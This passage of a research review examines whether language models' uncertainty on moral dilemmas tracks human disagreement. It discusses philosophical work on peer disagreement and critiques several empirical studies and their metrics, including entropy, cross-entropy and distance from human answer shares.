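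Even when the stakes are equal, a person may have to choose without being sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor who consults her colleagues and concludes that surgery and medication are equally good options for a patient. She can suspend judgment on which is better but still has to choose, since waiting is a choice too. If she always prescribes medication in such cases, that doesn't show she thinks it is better.

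### Whether disagreement should lower confidence

If other people's disagreement is a reason to be less sure of one's own answer, the entropy of human answers might be a rough guide to rational credence. Philosophers dispute whether disagreement is such a reason, and they mostly discuss *epistemic peers*, people who know the same evidence and arguments and are equally good at judging them.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that people should move their opinions towards those of peers who disagree with them. He imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. When they have disagreed before, each has been right equally often. Christensen thinks each should now be much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. The friend who got $43 might object that she has no reason to change her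 mind if her sum was correct. But she could say the same if 17 arithmetic experts at the table had all got $45, and ignoring them would clearly be irrational.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, takes the opposite view. He argues that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's disagreement doesn't by itself make it less rational for her to keep her belief. His later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, focuses on the claim that peers should give each other's opinions equal weight, which he attributes to Adam Elga among others. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in some claim, and their shared evidence supports 0.2. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly accepts that the peer who judged correctly may have some reason to move, but not that she should move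 as far as the one who made the mistake.

Agreement causes a similar problem. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they average their credences, both end up at 0.8, and each seems to have the other's support for a belief that neither had good reason to hold.

The dispute bears on whether a survey can show how uncertain a model should be. Christensen discusses Kelly's argument about two possible worlds in which people know the same arguments about a puzzle. In one world, opinion is evenly divided, so human entropy is 1 bit. In the other, everyone happens to find the same side convincing, so human entropy is 0. Kelly thinks a student of the puzzle should be equally confident in both worlds, because the arguments are the same. Christensen thinks she should be less confident where opinion is divided,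 because actual disagreement makes it more likely that she has made a mistake.

The restaurant case makes Christensen's position seem very plausible, at least for people whose reliability is known. Kelly's examples show that opinions can't replace the reasons behind them. More recently, *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) defends moving one's opinion towards those of one's peers.

### From a divided public to an uncertain model

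Suppose Christensen is broadly right. The argument that a model should be less certain about dilemmas that divide people still needs several premises:

1. The dilemma has a right answer, or at least one that the reasons support better.
2. The people on each side are about as likely as the model to find it.
3. They disagree about what is right, and not only about the facts of the case.
4. They reached their answers at least partly independently.
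5. Disagreement between equally reliable judges is evidence that any one of them may be mistaken, and should lower confidence.

If all five hold, the model should be less certain than it would be if everyone agreed with it.

Some philosophers would reject the first premise because they take persistent moral disagreement as a sign that there are no moral facts. Kelly sets this view aside and considers only questions that have an answer. If moral questions have no answers, it is unclear what a credence in a moral answer would be about, and the argument would need restating.

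The premise about reliability is harder to establish for moral questions than for restaurant bills, where people have a record of past successes. Two people who disagree about helping the dying parent probably also disagree about whether life is sacred and whether killing is worse than letting someone die. Each thinks the other is wrong about these related questions, and so has some reason to doubt the other's judgment about the parent. Defenders of equal weight can use this to explain why their view doesn't require people to give up every controversial belief. But the same reasoning could let anyone dismiss her opponents just because they disagree with her about a lot. A survey that records only "refuse" or "help" can't show which respondents should count as peers.

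Slavery is a useful test case because people once disagreed widely about it and now almost everyone condemns it. If a survey of free adults in a slaveholding society found that half called slavery acceptable and half called it wrong, the entropy of their answers would be 1 bit, and a model calibrated to human answer shares would give each answer a probability of 0.5. In the same survey today, the entropy would be near zero. People's opinions changed between the two surveys, but slavery was wrong at the time of both.

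The argument from disagreement handles this case better than simply matching the shares. Many defenders of slavery profited from it, so we have a reason to doubt their judgment without first deciding whether slavery is wrong. Christensen makes a similar point about a parent who believes her child is the best violinist in the school. The imagined survey also left out enslaved people, whose answers would have changed the shares considerably.

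But some people who defended slavery had nothing obvious to gain. On Christensen's view, an opponent of slavery who had no independent reason to think them less reliable than herself should have become somewhat less confident. This holds even though she was right, because evidence can be misleading. On Kelly's view, she could have remained just as confident if she had judged the arguments correctly. Neither view implies that the question was as close as the split in opinion.

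Agreement among people is no safer a guide than disagreement to how confident a model should be. Human answer shares are an even worse guide when everyone surveyed in a society accepts slavery. Human entropy is then zero, so a model that matched the shares would be completely certain of the wrong answer, and a ranking by human entropy would put slavery among the easiest questions in the set.

Disagreement about facts is a separate difficulty. Suppose everyone agrees that the child should refuse if treatment could relieve the parent's pain, and should help if it couldn't. The survey question doesn't mention treatment, so half the respondents assume that it would work and half assume that it wouldn't. Their answers split evenly, with an entropy of 1 bit, although they have no moral disagreement at all. A model with the same moral view and no further information would have a credence in helping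 of

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

The model's uncertainty would be reasonable, but it would be about medicine. Once the researcher adds that every treatment has failed, both the respondents and the model should be sure that the child ought to help. Kelly similarly separates the question of whether President Truman dropped the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union from whether he was justified in dropping it. People may disagree about the justification only because they disagree about his motives. A researcher studying moral uncertainty should therefore state the important facts in the dilemma or ask respondents what they assumed.

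Independence matters because it determines how much a split should count. Suppose there are two answers, initially equally likely to be right, and 100 people who judge independently, each with a 60% chance of choosing the right one. If 55 say "refuse" and 45 say "help", the odds in favour of "refuse" are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{55-45} \approx 58$$

or a probability of about 98%. Now suppose instead that the 55 all follow one tradition and the 45 all follow another, so that there are really only two independent judgments, and each is as likely to be right as the other. The probability falls to 50%. The same human response distribution could therefore support near-certainty or complete uncertainty, and neither figure has to equal the 55% that a model calibrated to human answer shares would give. Real opinions are probably somewhere in between, because people learn their moral views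 from each other but also think about them.

### What the entropy correlation can test

The entropy correlation tests whether a model's answers vary more on the dilemmas that divide people more, which is one part of calibration to human answer shares. It can't test calibration to correct answers, because it doesn't depend on which answer anyone chose.

A match between how much a model's answers vary and how evenly people split could be indirect evidence that the model's credences are rational, but only if two assumptions hold. First, a more even split must be a reason for more doubt across the dilemmas in the set. This is most plausible if the dilemmas state the relevant facts and the respondents are well informed, have no stake in the answer and reply in private. Second, the model's answers must vary more when its credences are closer to even. This needs separate evidence, because a model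 with near-even credences can still give the same answer every time.

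## What has been found on moral dilemmas

No published study seems to report the rank correlation between human entropy and output entropy for a set of moral dilemmas, though one may exist, because the literature on models and morality is large. In studies of other judgements, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the two entropies for emotion labels, and Moore and colleagues compared models' entropy with disagreement among survey respondents. For moral dilemmas, researchers have instead measured how often models give near-even or minority answers, or how far models' probabilities are from people's.

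*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' uncertainty with the stability of their verdicts. For each scenario, the study computed the entropy of 14 of a model's verdicts and held back one more. It then altered the scenario and checked whether the new verdict differed from the one held back. Across four models, verdicts flipped more often on scenarios with higher entropy. Output entropy therefore gives some indication of how settled a model's own verdict is, but the study did not compare it with human votes.

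Five studies compare models with people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses scenarios from MoralChoice, and *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios in the style of the Moral Machine. The other three are Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study, Russo and colleagues' work on rewritten Reddit posts, and an earlier attempt by Senthilkumar and colleagues to train models on the Scruples data.

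| Study | Models tested | Main comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | share of near-even answers |
| Dickerson and colleagues | 9, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B | share of minority answers |
| Russo and colleagues | 10, including GPT-4o mini, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B | distance between answer shares |
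| Senthilkumar and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | cross-entropy |
| Kwon and colleagues | 32 open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 | distance between moral preferences |

None of these models came out in 2026, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

A useful baseline for all five studies is an imaginary model that ignores the dilemma and tosses a coin. It is maximally uncertain about every question, even those on which people agree, so its uncertainty can't track human disagreement. If this model would score well on some measure, a good score on that measure isn't evidence that a real model's uncertainty tracks disagreement.

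### Near-even answers

Sauter and Schirmer reused 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' high-ambiguity scenarios and their method of sampling 60 answers across six question forms. They also added new versions of each scenario. One version spells out the good that breaking a rule would do, another describes the suffering it would relieve, and a third makes the person affected a relative or friend, for example by changing hostages to "your family".

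They then surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw only one version of a scenario, so about 33 people answered each version. For 12 of the 20 scenarios, between 30% and 70% of people who saw the original version chose to break the rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models had probabilities of breaking the rule in that range on at most 4 of the 20.

With 33 respondents, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 9 percentage points, so a few scenarios may be on the wrong side of the cut-off, but that could hardly explain a gap between 12 and 4. The sample is narrow, since 71% of the participants were under 35 and 86% had a European cultural background. They were also told to follow their gut feeling, and a more reflective group might have split differently.

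Two small, older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, came close to the human figure, giving near-even answers on 50% to 65% of the scenarios. To check whether these were the scenarios that divided people, Sauter and Schirmer sorted the scenarios into three classes by whether people mostly broke the rule, mostly kept it or split roughly evenly (between 40% and 60%), and sorted each model's answers the same way. The two small models matched people's class on only 30% and 35% of scenarios, about what random guessing would achieve. GPT-4o mini did best, at 65%, while GPT-5.1 reached 45%.

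Sauter and Schirmer attribute the small models' indecision to random noise, which seems right for Mistral. But some of Llama 2's apparent indecision could come from refusals. It refused or gave invalid answers far more often than the other models, and the study follows MoralChoice in scoring a question form with no valid answers as 0.5, which looks the same as an even split.

Cross-entropy, where lower is better, makes Llama 2 look better than it is. Llama 2 has the best score of all 22 models, at 0.74, compared with 1.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.44 for GPT-5.1. But if these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a coin flip that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69 and beat every model. Cross-entropy severely penalises firm answers that many people reject. On a dilemma that splits people evenly, a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.99 scores 2.31, whichever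 answer it picks. The newer models' high scores therefore show that they are too firm to match the human shares, but not whether they are less firm on the more divisive scenarios.

Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, gave near-even answers on half of the 20 scenarios. It had the second-best cross-entropy (0.76), and its answers fell in the same class as people's on 45% of the scenarios. Its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave firmer answers on these scenarios but had the same rate of agreement with people and a worse cross-entropy (1.84).

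In the larger set of 302 original scenarios, most models' probabilities similarly cluster near 0 and 1, and the clusters are sharper in newer and larger models. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, which might have made the probabilities more extreme on close calls. When they switched it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, the average probability of breaking the rule moved by less than 2 percentage points on these scenarios. The lack of reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the extreme probabilities, although changes in opposite directions could cancel in the average.

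For each scenario, Sauter and Schirmer measured how much a new version changed the share of people who would break the rule, and how much it changed the model's probability of doing so. The Spearman correlations between these two sets of changes range from -0.33 to 0.61, depending on the model and the kind of version. For GPT-4o mini, they are 0.40 for consequences, 0.50 for suffering and 0.28 for relationships. These correlations do not measure whether a model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement.

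The share of people who choose an action can change without any change in how much people disagree. If 30% of people would smuggle medicine for a stranger and 70% would do so for their own child, the share rises by 40 percentage points, but the entropy is 0.88 bits in both versions. A model could follow every such change and still be equally firm in all its answers. The changes in people's answers are also very noisy. They average between 8 and 12 points, and with 33 people per version, each has a standard error of up to about 12 points.

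The survey contains human shares and model probabilities for the same scenarios, which the entropy test requires, but 20 scenarios are too few to estimate rho precisely.

### Firm answers about kidneys

Dickerson and colleagues asked models to make 14 choices about which patient should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. In nine choices they differed in only one of these, and in the other five the models had to weigh several against each other. Each model gave 840 answers, 60 for each choice.

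Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest share of minority answers, at 0.24% (2 of 840). Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest, at 6.19% (52 of 840), still far below the 17.31% among people. A minority answer here seems to mean one that differs from the model's own usual choice. Claude consistently preferred patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people, so its share would be much higher if its answers were compared with the human majority's.

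The percentages also limit the average entropies. If 17.31% of human choices go against the majority, mean human entropy is at most 0.66 bits. By the same reasoning, mean output entropy is at most 0.33 bits for Claude and 0.02 for Llama. Like the near-even answers, these limits show a large difference in overall spread, but they don't show whether the models' few minority answers came on the choices that divide people most.

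A related experiment suggests why the models' answers vary so little. Dickerson and colleagues built eight patient profiles, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or recovering from cancer. They compared how 289 people and the models chose between every pair. People mostly put age first, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and was recovering from cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the one who drank less often. A model that follows a rule like this gives a firm answer even if every other consideration favors the other patient, so its output entropy would stay near zero on the choices that people find close.

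The researchers also tested choices that earlier work had found to be either clear or controversial. In the clear cases, usually more than 90% of people agreed with each other, and the models sided with them. In several of the controversial cases, most models favoured the patient whom only a minority of people chose. Dickerson and colleagues treat this as misalignment in the cases that matter most. We can learn from this pattern how models weigh factors such as criminal records and dependents. But a model that sides with the minority disagrees with far fewer people when they split 55/45 than when they split 90/10, so some of this pattern would appear even if the models were no worse at hard cases.

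Dickerson and colleagues let models express indecision about which of two patients should get a kidney by adding the option to flip a coin. Models seldom chose it, and although Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others, it still did so much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with four other options: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information. The wording somewhat affected the responses of Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. The models' decisiveness is therefore not just a result of forcing them to choose.

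People were undecided at fairly similar rates across the 14 choices. Even if a model flipped a coin exactly as often as people do, these data would give little basis for judging which choices warrant a coin flip.

### Distance from people at different levels of consensus

Russo and colleagues used many more dilemmas, 1,618 rewritten Reddit posts. For each post, they asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given, about 32 on average. They then measured the total variation distance, which here is the gap between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's replies that did.

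The best single model, o1, was 23 percentage points from people on average, and the worst, DBRX, was 34. Drawing the verdicts from a "council" of all ten models reduced the distance only to 22 points. Giving a model the age and gender of an imaginary Reddit user didn't help.

The distance was small when at least 90% of people agreed and grew as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, it was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the council. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

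However, any model that firmly sides with the majority would show the same pattern. If a model always calls something acceptable, the distance is 45 points when 55% of people agree and 5 points when 95% do. For the coin, the distance grows as consensus rises. The table gives approximate distances for the coin and for a model that always sides with the majority, using the middle of each range of consensus.

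| Share of people in the majority | Model that always sides with the majority | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 45 points | 5 points |
| 60–70% | 35 | 15 |
| 70–80% | 25 | 25 |
| 80–90% | 15 | 35 |
| 90–100% | 5 | 45 |
| All dilemmas | 25 | 25 |

Russo and colleagues had nearly the same number of dilemmas in each range, so both imaginary models average about 25 points. That is as good as GPT-4o mini and better than seven of the ten models. The council does only 3 points better than the imaginary models.

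A model's distance from people can grow with human disagreement even when its uncertainty has a high rank correlation with that disagreement. Suppose a model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.80 when people split evenly and 0.99 when they split 95/5. Its distance from people is larger on the divided dilemma (30 points against 4), but so is its output entropy (0.72 bits against 0.08). The model ranks the two dilemmas correctly but gives the majority's answer too high a probability on both.

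The real models were probably somewhere between this one and a model that always gives the same verdict on a given dilemma. Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict, usually "acceptable", on the most divided dilemmas. But on dilemmas where the majority is below 60%, a model that never varied its verdict would differ from people by at least 40 percentage points. The GPT models differed by 34 points on average, so their answers must have varied on some of these dilemmas. The published averages don't show whether their answers varied more on these dilemmas than on the easy ones.

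The study reports the entropy of the reasons that people and models gave, but not of their verdicts. A language model extracted the moral values mentioned in each explanation, such as autonomy, care or honesty, and the researchers grouped these into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

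For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues then computed the entropy of the values cited, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was wider on dilemmas that divided people. So as people's verdicts diverged, models didn't broaden their reasons as much as people did. This matters for advice, since a user may learn more from the reasons than from the verdict. Value entropy can't replace output entropy, because people can cite ten different values for the same verdict or all cite fairness for opposite verdicts.

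### Training and prompting for disagreement

In 2024, Senthilkumar and colleagues made an early attempt to bring models' probabilities closer to people's by fine-tuning three open models on the shares of votes in the Scruples data. They compared the models' token probabilities with human votes before and after fine-tuning. In one example of the mismatch they wanted to reduce, four in five annotators thought that being angry at a distrustful boyfriend was less ethical than posting amateur piano recordings. Mistral gave a 95% probability to the recordings being less ethical, which was the minority view. GPT-4 gave a 99.8% probability to the anger being less ethical, which matched the majority view but was well above the 80% of annotators who held it.

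Fine-tuning lowered the cross-entropy of all three models on both parts of the dataset.

| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

The coin again scores 0.693, assuming natural logarithms. On the Dilemmas, all three models were worse than the coin before training, and only Llama was better afterwards, by about 0.01. Lourie and colleagues' estimate implies that the best possible score for these pairs is far lower, at 0.72 bits, or about 0.50 on this scale. Training mostly stopped the models from being confidently wrong, but the scores give almost no evidence that they learned which pairs people disagree about. The gains on the Anecdotes are more convincing, especially for Llama.

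Senthilkumar and colleagues also used a loss based on the vote counts, which fell by between 5% and 32%. On the Dilemmas, untrained GPT-4o had the best cross-entropy of the untrained models but the worst score on this second loss. It usually gave one answer a probability of about 90%, whatever the scenario. The two losses rank GPT-4o differently because they give different weights to favoring the answer most people chose and to being overconfident, so neither isolates whether a model is uncertain where people disagree.

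Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people about which patient should get a kidney, then tested them on ten further decisions by each person. When the models had to pick a patient, their accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A decision tree, a far simpler program, reached 78% when fitted to the same decisions. The models' accuracy also rose when they could choose to flip a coin, which none of them did before training and all of them did fairly often afterwards.

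However, the person had picked a patient in more than 60% of the cases where the fine-tuned models flipped a coin, and the models did not flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models to be indecisive but did not teach them when to be.

These numbers may be weaker evidence of misplaced indecision than they appear, because each test decision comes from one person and the model has to guess what that person did. Suppose people flip a coin on 30% of decisions, and whether they do so depends on the person rather than the patients. A model that also flips a coin 30% of the time would match the human shares exactly. But 70% of its flips would fall on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 70% of the person's flips. To test whether a model's indecision is misplaced, researchers would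 need many people's answers to each choice, so they could compare rates of indecision between choices.

Russo and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the model. Their method, *Dynamic Moral Profiling*, is based on the idea that people reach different verdicts because they care about different things. They start with how often people cite each of the 60 values in dilemmas on a given topic. For each verdict, they randomly draw a small set of values and weights from those frequencies and prompt the model to judge the dilemma by them. One reply might give most weight to honesty and the next to family harmony.

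The average distance from people fell from the council's 22 points to 8. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The values cited also became more varied, with an entropy of 0.52.

The coin would do just as well on the most divided dilemmas, but it would be 45 points away on the ones where people agree. An average of 8 points over the whole set therefore requires firm answers where people agree and mixed answers where they are divided. The method plausibly produces this pattern because randomly varying the values changes the verdict only when the values conflict. Honesty, care and fairness all lead to the same verdict on someone who has stolen a friend's savings, but the verdict on someone who has skipped a sister's wedding to look after a sick friend may depend on which value comes first.

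Russo and colleagues also tried profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as loyalty and authority. These profiles didn't improve on the earlier results, so adding moral variety to the prompt doesn't always help.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's answers can vary roughly where people disagree, but the reported error of 5 points is surprisingly small. Even if a model's true probability exactly matched the human share on an evenly split dilemma, the share observed in 32 independent replies would miss it by 7 points on average. Drawing replies from several models in turn could reduce this error, but someone should replicate the result before others rely on it. The researchers also took the value frequencies from the same dataset on which they measured the improvement. They used only the frequencies for each topic, so this overlap probably raised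 the measured improvement less than using the explanations for each dilemma would have.

### Confidence and dropout

Kwon and colleagues added randomness to the model itself. They gave 32 open models scenarios in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and measured the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token after "Case". Together, the two tokens had about 98% of the probability on average.

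The scenarios covered nine moral dimensions, with 1,000 scenarios for each. They included age (younger or older people), numbers (more or fewer people), species (humans or pets) and intervention (swerving or staying on course). Kwon and colleagues defined a model's confidence as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the likelier answer. It is 0 for an even split, 0.64 for a 90/10 split and 1 for complete certainty.

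Confidence varied more from one model to another than from one dimension to another. Most Gemma models were confident about everything, while Llama models tended to be much less confident. Researchers compute the entropy correlation separately for each model, so it depends on variation within a model rather than differences between models. People in the original Moral Machine experiment strongly preferred to save more lives but had only a weak preference between swerving and staying on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both.

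Of the results in the five studies, this comes closest to showing that models' uncertainty doesn't track human disagreement. But it compares only nine broad averages. A model could be equally confident about numbers and intervention overall, yet less certain on the individual scenarios within each that divide people most.

Kwon and colleagues then applied *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of a model's internal connections. Developers often use it during training, but here the researchers switched off 5% or 10% of the model's attention weights while it was answering. To see what this did to the models' uncertainty, they split it into two parts:

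$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The equation has the same structure as the ones for pooled communities and question forms, but it uses scenarios instead. Total entropy is calculated from the average probability over all scenarios, conditional entropy is the mean output entropy, and mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the scenario.

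If a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 on every scenario, total and conditional entropy are both 0.47 bits and mutual information is zero. If the probability is 0.9 on half the scenarios and 0.1 on the other half, conditional entropy is still 0.47 bits, but total entropy is 1 bit and mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged. So the models' answers became more evenly divided between the two cases over the whole set, while their average uncertainty on a single scenario barely changed. One possible cause is a weaker position bias, since a model that nearly always outputs "Case 1" has a low total entropy.

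With this split, researchers can mistake a model's own randomness for sensitivity to the scenario. Suppose dropout makes a model give "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 on half its runs and 0.1 on the other half, regardless of the scenario. If researchers ran each scenario once, they would find a mutual information of 0.53 bits, although the answers did not depend on the scenarios. A user who asked the same question many times would get each answer about half the time, an entropy of 1 bit. To tell randomness from sensitivity, researchers would need to run each scenario many times and average its probabilities before computing the entropy.

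### Whether noise alone could explain the improvement

Kwon and colleagues also found that dropout brought most models closer to people's moral preferences. For each of the nine dimensions $s$, they estimated how much a feature, such as being young, changes the chance that a character survives. This gives nine numbers for people, $\delta_{h,s}$, and nine for a model, $\delta_{m,s}$. The distance between them is

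$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{9} (\delta_{h,s} - \delta_{m,s})^2}$$

With 10% dropout, Llama-3.1-70B's distance from people fell from 0.70 to 0.55. Of the 32 models, 24 moved closer to people, 7 moved further away and 1 did not change. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that less confident models make choices more like people's.

Noise alone could produce much of this improvement. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a model's choices are coin tosses, each of its preferences shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon)\delta_{m,s}$. Suppose people's preferences on two dimensions are 0.5 and 0.1, and a model's are 0.9 and 0.5. The distance between them is 0.57. If half of the model's choices are coin tosses, its preferences become 0.45 and 0.25, and the distance falls to 0.16. The coin tosses reduce the distance by weakening preferences that were too strong, even though the model has learned nothing about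 people.

In general, a small number of coin tosses reduces the distance whenever

$$\sum_s \delta_{h,s}\,\delta_{m,s} < \sum_s \delta_{m,s}^2$$

Noise reduces the distance if the model's preferences are mostly like people's but stronger, or mostly opposed to people's. It increases the distance if they are like people's but weaker, so the seven models that moved away from people don't rule out this explanation.

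The models that improved most had started far from people, as one would expect if noise were weakening bad preferences. Qwen3-1.7B's distance from people, for example, fell from 1.81 to 1.30. The researchers also had three people judge 100 of this model's answers without knowing which version had produced them. The mean squared error between the model and the people fell from 0.37 to 0.26. Even the improved model did worse than predicting 0.5 for every answer, which gives an error of at most 0.25.

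Russo and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which adds randomness without changing the model, brought all ten models' answers closer to people's, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

At least one result is hard to explain by coin tosses. Qwen3-8B tended to save fewer people over more without dropout, but preferred to save more with it. Coin tosses can weaken a preference but can't reverse it, so dropout must have changed how this model responded to the scenarios. It may have disrupted whatever had caused the odd preference. Kwon and colleagues are cautious about using dropout as a remedy. They note that it can make preferences on some dimensions, such as age and species, less like people's, and they argue that models should learn uncertainty from data instead.

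A fairer test would compare dropout with the original model after replacing enough of the original's answers with coin tosses to make them equally varied. The entropy correlation could also help distinguish dropout from coin tosses. Replacing answers at the same rate on every dilemma moves all the probabilities towards 0.5 by the same proportion, which leaves the order of the output entropies, and therefore rho, unchanged. Coin tosses of this kind therefore couldn't explain any rise in rho under dropout.

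## What has been found on other contested judgements

Researchers have correlated human disagreement with model uncertainty, item by item, on other questions that divide people. Annotators disagree about which emotion a comment expresses, survey respondents about social policy, and experts about what an interviewee values. The results suggest what size of correlation to expect on moral dilemmas, and how low a correlation would have to be to count as weak.

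### Emotions in Reddit comments

Inoshita and colleagues came closest to the entropy test, using 2,000 Reddit comments and a set of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). Four general-purpose models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) each labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The share of a model's replies that gave each label became its output distribution. Rho was 0.20 to 0.24 for these models and 0.47 for a small version of RoBERTa trained on human labels.

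The general-purpose models were instructed to select every emotion that applied, so a model that answers "joy and surprise" in all 40 replies has an entropy of 1 bit even though its reply never changes. For GPT-5.4-mini, rho was already 0.22 at a temperature of 0, where its ten replies should be nearly identical, and it was 0.21 at a temperature of 1. Most of its correlation probably comes from listing more emotions for the comments that people label differently. That is a reasonable response to an ambiguous comment, but it isn't possible in a forced choice between "refuse" and "help". For the other three models, rho rose from between 0.11 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0 to about 0.21 at 1, so variation between replies did contribute to their correlation.

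Inoshita and colleagues conclude that matching human uncertainty requires training on human labels rather than a larger model. The need for human labels is plausible, although RoBERTa also had the advantage of exact probabilities, while the others had only 40 replies per comment. The study does not establish that a larger model wouldn't help, because all four general-purpose models were small.

The researchers also tried to correct the distributions after the models produced them. They measured the difference between the models' and people's distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

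- Temperature scaling reduced the gap by only 1% to 4%.
- Bias correction subtracts the average amount by which a model overuses each emotion. Three of the models saw far too much disapproval, for example. The correction helped those three but made Qwen3-8B worse.
- Isotonic regression fits a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into a human rate without ever reversing the order. It worked best for the same three models, with reductions of 12% to 14%, and again made Qwen3-8B slightly worse.

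Isotonic regression also raised the entropy correlation, but the three models it helped still had a divergence of about 0.5, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa.

The models rely partly on wording. How often a model named gratitude for a comment correlated strongly with how often people did (0.63 to 0.76), probably because grateful people tend to write "thank you". For realisation, which is rarely signalled by a typical word, the correlation was 0.06 to 0.18.

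Wording also matters when the texts are about morality. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied how people and two older language models, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, identify moral foundations such as care and loyalty, or values such as honesty, in texts. RoBERTa's uncertainty matched human variation better when it was trained on the spread of annotators' labels. Complex texts, and texts with a strongly positive or negative tone, were associated with variation in both people and the better-matched models. Recognising which value a text expresses has a clearer right answer than deciding what someone should do, but the result suggests checking for the effect of complexity in moral dilemmas too. If long, complicated dilemmas produce more varied answers from both people and models, their entropies could correlate even if the moral conflict played no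 part.

### Survey questions and general knowledge

Moore and colleagues have published three studies of whether models are uncertain about the same questions as groups of people. The first used the 38 Pew questions and eight measures of model uncertainty. The most successful measure was *top-k entropy*, the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens, whether or not they are answer letters. Two other measures also passed the cut-off of 0.3 for most models, but they compare individual answers with their popularity, so they don't test whether a model is unsure about the questions that divide people. A regression that combined five of the measures predicted human entropy on held-out questions with a correlation of about 0.5. This is encouraging, but the regression was fitted to only about 25 questions each time.

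In the second study, Moore and colleagues used 2,998 questions from American opinion surveys conducted between 2017 and 2023. In all ten Llama and Mistral models, choice entropy, top-k entropy and entropy over the whole vocabulary each had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.5 with human entropy. In the first study, top-k entropy tracked human uncertainty less well in larger models. That pattern disappeared with the larger set of questions, so it may have been a chance result of using only 38 questions.

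These are among the highest correlations in this literature, but some of their size may come from the number of answer options. The questions had 3.77 options on average, and some had many more than others. More options allow a higher entropy for people and models alike. Suppose half the questions have two options, with a mean human entropy of 0.7 bits, and half have four, with a mean of 1.5, and that human entropy has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each half. Now take a model that gives every option the same probability. Its entropy is 1 bit on all the two-option questions and 2 bits on all the four-option ones, and the correlation with human entropy is

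$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2}} = 0.8$$

A model's entropy might correlate with human entropy even if the model responds only to the number of answer options. Llama 3.2 1B gives some reason to worry about this. It chose the most popular answer 27.1% of the time, when chance would give about 26.5%, yet its entropy correlated with human entropy at 0.5 or more. Dividing each entropy by the maximum for that number of options would reduce the problem, as would computing the correlation separately for questions with two, three and four options. The problem doesn't arise for a set of moral dilemmas that all have two answers.

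The researchers also removed answers such as "don't know" before computing human entropy. This made sense for comparing choices, but it excluded the respondents who were most openly unsure.

The third and largest study is Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 15 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which makes 30 in all. The human data came from three sets of questions:

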